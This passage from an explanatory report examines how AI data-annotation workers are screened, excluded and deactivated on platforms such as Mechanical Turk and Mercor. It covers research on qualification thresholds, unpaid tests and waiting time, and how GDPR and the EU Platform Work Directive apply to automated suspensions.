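Researchers rarely report how many approved tasks they require workers to have completed, so Kummerfeld looked for the typical minimum in Amazon's blog, workers' forums and guides for requesters. Three of Amazon's posts used 5,000 and a fourth used 10,000. He then collected Reddit posts in which workers said how long they took to reach 5,000. Their answers ranged from a month to a year, with a median of 2.25 months.

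His abstract calls this full-time effort, but his calculation assumes 20 hours a week. On that assumption, the 5,000 tasks take almost 200 hours, or about 140 seconds each. Earlier research he cites found that 80% of the tasks open to new workers paid less than ten cents. At ten cents each, a worker would earn $500 for 5,000 tasks, over $900 less than the same hours would pay at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

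The estimate comes from a few Reddit threads, and only people who had reached 5,000 could say how long it took. Those who gave up earlier also did low-paid work but never reached the better tasks.

Kummerfeld also tested whether requesters needed such a high minimum. He divided workers into 15 groups by approval rate and number of approved tasks, then had about 15 people from each group do one of two language tasks. He concluded that requesters could lower the minimum to 2,500 approved tasks without much loss of quality, which would halve the work needed to qualify. With groups this small, he could have missed a moderate difference. The approval rate mattered more, and workers below 99% did consistently worse on both tasks.

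A 99% approval cutoff makes unfair rejections very harmful to workers. Suppose Elif has 2,000 approved tasks and no rejections when a requester wrongly rejects a batch of 50. Her approval rate drops to 97.6%, and she needs another 2,950 approvals in a row to get back to 99%. At 140 seconds each, that takes about 115 hours. Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Problems with Proxies*, describe workers who took extremely low-paid tasks to rebuild their ratings after mass rejections.

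### Tests built on guesses

Rothschild and colleagues interviewed 52 requesters in the United States, 38 of whom used crowd work for research and 14 for commercial products. Many had only a vague idea who their workers were and thought of them as the general public. They filtered workers with rules they had picked up from colleagues, web searches or trial and error. One required 50 completed tasks and another 1,000. One wanted only native English speakers, which would exclude fluent immigrants. Another recorded keystrokes, taking rapid repeated clicks as a sign of a bot.

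Requesters also estimated how long tasks should take. Twelve made a rough guess, nine timed their colleagues, and only three ran a formal pilot with workers. Some requesters reject work that arrives too quickly, so a minimum time based on the requester's own speed can exclude the most practised workers. Someone who draws boxes around objects in photographs all day will be much faster than a requester who has tried it on a few images.

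Some requesters paid for screening tests, but many more did not. Because each requester set their own test, workers often had to prove the same skill repeatedly. Suppose an unpaid test takes 15 minutes, a third of applicants pass, and the project offers an hour's work for $15. An average applicant spends 45 minutes on tests for each project they get into, so they earn about $8.60 an hour once that time is counted.

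Rothschild and colleagues argue that these makeshift tests also damage the datasets. Their interviews are good evidence of how requesters chose the tests, but the researchers didn't compare data collected with and without the tests. Earlier experiments showed that some tests remove a lot of careless work. The researchers also found their interviewees largely through students' contacts and online forums, so the counts may not be typical of all requesters.

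### Waiting for work and losing it

Even after qualifying, workers can spend many unpaid hours waiting for tasks. The Communications Workers of America and its partner TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 for the union's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available.

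The median respondent worked 29 paid hours a week at $15 an hour. Three unpaid hours of waiting each week would lower the hourly rate to about $13.60. The union has an interest in showing poor conditions, and a shortage of tasks can cause waiting even without screening. But workers can't always tell whether screening or a shortage is the cause. On Toloka, as described earlier, a ban could look just like a shortage of tasks.

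Expert work pays better but can end just as suddenly. Katya, the former journalist in 凤凰网's feature, started her first Mercor project, and it stopped two days later. A few days after that, a supervisor told everyone it was cancelled. She had been saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat. Mercor then offered her another project on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed. She took it and worked until she had to sleep.

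Nothing in her account suggests she had failed a check. Passing the screening had put her in a pool of available people, with no guarantee of work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes others in this workforce as professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Many of them probably can't afford to turn down an offer or argue with a reviewer.

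As Cox reported, contractors on OpenAI projects can also lose their work over AI use, and reviewers may not tell them what looked suspicious. Whether such a removal is fair depends on how the company confirms the AI use and whether the contractor can answer the accusation before being removed.

Figures from other kinds of platform work suggest that mistaken removals can be common. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, describe a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared, so roughly one in seven respondents had lost access over something they were later cleared of. The true rate of mistakes could be higher, since some workers may never have appealed, or lower, since workers with a grievance may have been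 more likely to answer the survey.

### How the costs return to the data

A worker who needs a 99% approval rate has good reason to avoid difficult items. Suppose a hard comparison carries a 5% risk of rejection. Twenty of them will bring, on average, 19 approvals and one rejection, and the worker then needs 80 more approvals without another rejection to reach 99%. Unless the hard comparisons pay much more, a careful worker near the cutoff will skip them. The requester may then get poor judgments on the hard comparisons, where she most needs help.

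In Kummerfeld's experiment, workers turned down an unfamiliar task far more often than a familiar one. For the unfamiliar task, workers had to mark every mention of a particular person or thing in a document, using an unusual interface. 657 people opened it and returned it unfinished, while 216 completed it. For the familiar task, which was rating how positive a text was, 30 people returned it and 224 completed it.

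More workers returned the unfamiliar task in the groups that performed best on it. Some may have left because they doubted their ability, which would have improved the results. Others may have been capable but thought the pay too low or feared a rejection. Kummerfeld didn't ask workers why they returned the task, so we can't tell these explanations apart from his data.

Pressure can also make workers accept tasks they shouldn't. Drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they took unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings. An annotator who fears losing access might accept a medical question she isn't qualified to judge. In the Communications Workers of America survey, 87% of respondents said they were regularly assigned tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of those given an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the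 work accurately.

Higher pay alone may not ensure good work. Three reviewers of Kummerfeld's text-rating task reported earning the equivalent of $22 to $51 an hour, yet workers with lower approval rates did poorly.

### Automatic decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, already restricts automatic removal. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract and decisions the person has explicitly agreed to. In those cases, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

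The Dutch data protection authority applied this rule to Uber in 2026. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer reviews, and permanently deactivated them if the low reviews continued. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the practices but is appealing the fine.

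A data-work platform that automatically closes accounts for low scores would be doing much the same. A ten-day ban from a single project, as in Toloka's examples, is a less clear case. It might cost one worker a few dollars and another most of that month's income, and only the second could easily argue that the effect was significant.

### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, adds more specific protections. It applies to work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based, so it would cover an annotator in Spain working for an American platform but not an annotator in Kenya working for a Dutch one.

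To count as a digital labour platform, a company must provide a service at least partly online and at a customer's request. Organising paid work by individuals must be an essential part of the service, and the company must use automated systems to monitor workers or help make decisions about them. The directive's preamble mentions microwork, such as tagging, but excludes sites that only advertise jobs. A specialist firm like Mercor plausibly qualifies when the work is done in the EU, since it organises the work and monitors people with software.

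The directive makes it easier for people to establish that they are employees, but most of its rules on automated management also protect the self-employed. Several bear directly on screening:

- Before recruitment starts, applicants must receive information about any automated systems the platform will use to select them. This would plausibly cover an AI interview.
- By the first working day, workers must know the grounds on which automated systems may lead to a suspension or a refusal to pay.
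- A human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account.
- If software made or supported such a decision, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day it takes effect.
- The worker can speak to a contact person and request a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

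According to the preamble, "restrict" includes any limit on a person's ability to work through the account, such as reduced access to assignments. Toloka's automatic ten-day ban would therefore probably need a human decision.

The rights to reasons and review don't cover "business users", a category from another EU law for people who sell goods or services to consumers through a platform. Most freelance annotators should keep these rights, because their customers are AI companies rather than consumers.

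A platform that must give reasons can't just tell a worker that his account is closed for "quality". If it suspects he used AI, it could name the rule and the submissions in question without listing every clue, though regulators or courts may require more.

The directive also limits identity checks. A platform may compare a worker's new selfie with an earlier photograph the worker supplied, if data protection law otherwise allows it. The platform must not identify someone by searching a database of other people's faces, which rules out one way to find duplicate accounts. It also must not use monitoring software to collect personal data while a person is neither working nor offering to work.

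Workers can also ask a platform to transfer their ratings and reviews to another company. This could reduce repeated testing, but the directive doesn't require the new platform to accept them. Companies that break the rules on automated management can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which is the same maximum as under the GDPR.

Member states had to put all this into national law by 2 December 2026. All but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli reported that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the necessary laws. The fourth country appears to be Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists with the other three.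 Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Until a government passes a national law to implement the directive, workers there generally can't enforce it against a private company. The GDPR applies without such a law, so an annotator in Germany can already rely on it.

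Outside the EU, protection will depend on national law. The International Labour Organization adopted a treaty on platform work in June, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), but it will bind only the countries that ratify it.

### Suspensions and private lists

The directive places duties on platforms, but a requester is normally a platform's customer. If she adds Ben's ID to her block list, he can't do her tasks but can still work for other requesters. Because the platform's software enforces her list, Ben could argue that the platform has restricted his access to assignments and must give him reasons. The platform could reply that a human customer made the choice. National courts may have to decide between them.

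The table shows how the two laws plausibly apply to work done in the EU, once the directive is part of national law.

| What happens | Platform Work Directive | GDPR's rule on automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's software suspends an account by itself | Breaks the rule that a human must decide | Probably applies |
| Platform staff suspend an account after software flags it | Worker gets written reasons and can request a review | Applies if staff merely approve whatever the software recommends |
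| A requester's automatic rule shuts a worker out of her project | Platform may owe a human decision and reasons | Applies only if losing the project has a significant effect |
| A requester adds a worker to her private list by hand | Probably no duty on her; the platform's duty is uncertain | Doesn't apply, because a human decided |

Even in the last case, the requester may have other duties under the GDPR. Worker IDs kept with notes such as "suspected cheat" are probably personal data. If the GDPR covers her, she would need a legal basis for keeping such a list, and she should keep it accurate and delete entries she no longer needs. A worker could normally ask to see what she has recorded about him.

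A list that many requesters share affects a worker more like a suspension. CloudResearch's blocked group on Mechanical Turk, for example, could shut a worker out of many researchers' studies at once. A specialist firm that recruits workers and assigns their projects can't easily present removing a worker as one customer's private choice.

### Safeguards requesters can adopt

Requesters can treat workers better without waiting for these laws. The simplest change is to pay workers for taking tests, which can be cheap. For *EGONORMIA*, Rezaei and colleagues paid all 350 applicants $1 each. Paying only those who passed would have saved about $235 and left roughly 235 people unpaid for their work.

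Kummerfeld recommends that requesters offer a short task with few or no entry requirements, then put the people who do it well on an allow list. This lets workers qualify through a test of the skill the requester needs instead of months of unrelated work. If a requester still wants a minimum number of approved tasks, Kummerfeld suggests a preliminary trial to find the lowest number that works.

Rothschild and colleagues propose that requesters disclose their criteria, involve workers in designing tests, allow appeals and accept independent audits. They didn't test these proposals, but there is some evidence that telling people what they got wrong can help, as it did in the *VQA Therapy* project.

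Expiry dates limit the harm of a mistaken exclusion. The length of an exclusion should depend on the reason for it. A tag that stops Dmitri from checking his own answers can expire when the checking is finished, while proven fraud may justify a permanent ban. If a worker was excluded for low scores, the requester can require a new test when the exclusion ends.

In the earlier example of gold items, the requester removed everyone who got two or fewer of five items right, which excluded 50 guessers but also about eight careful workers. If all 58 take a fresh ten-item test with a pass mark of eight, about seven of the careful workers will get back in, along with three guessers. This requires 580 test answers. She should still limit retakes, because they help guessers.

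A retest can't settle an accusation of AI use or account sharing, because the worker's skill isn't in dispute. The worker needs to know which submissions are suspected and to have a chance to show drafts or explain how he did the work. Someone other than the reviewer who removed him should decide the appeal, for the same reason that writers shouldn't check their own answers.
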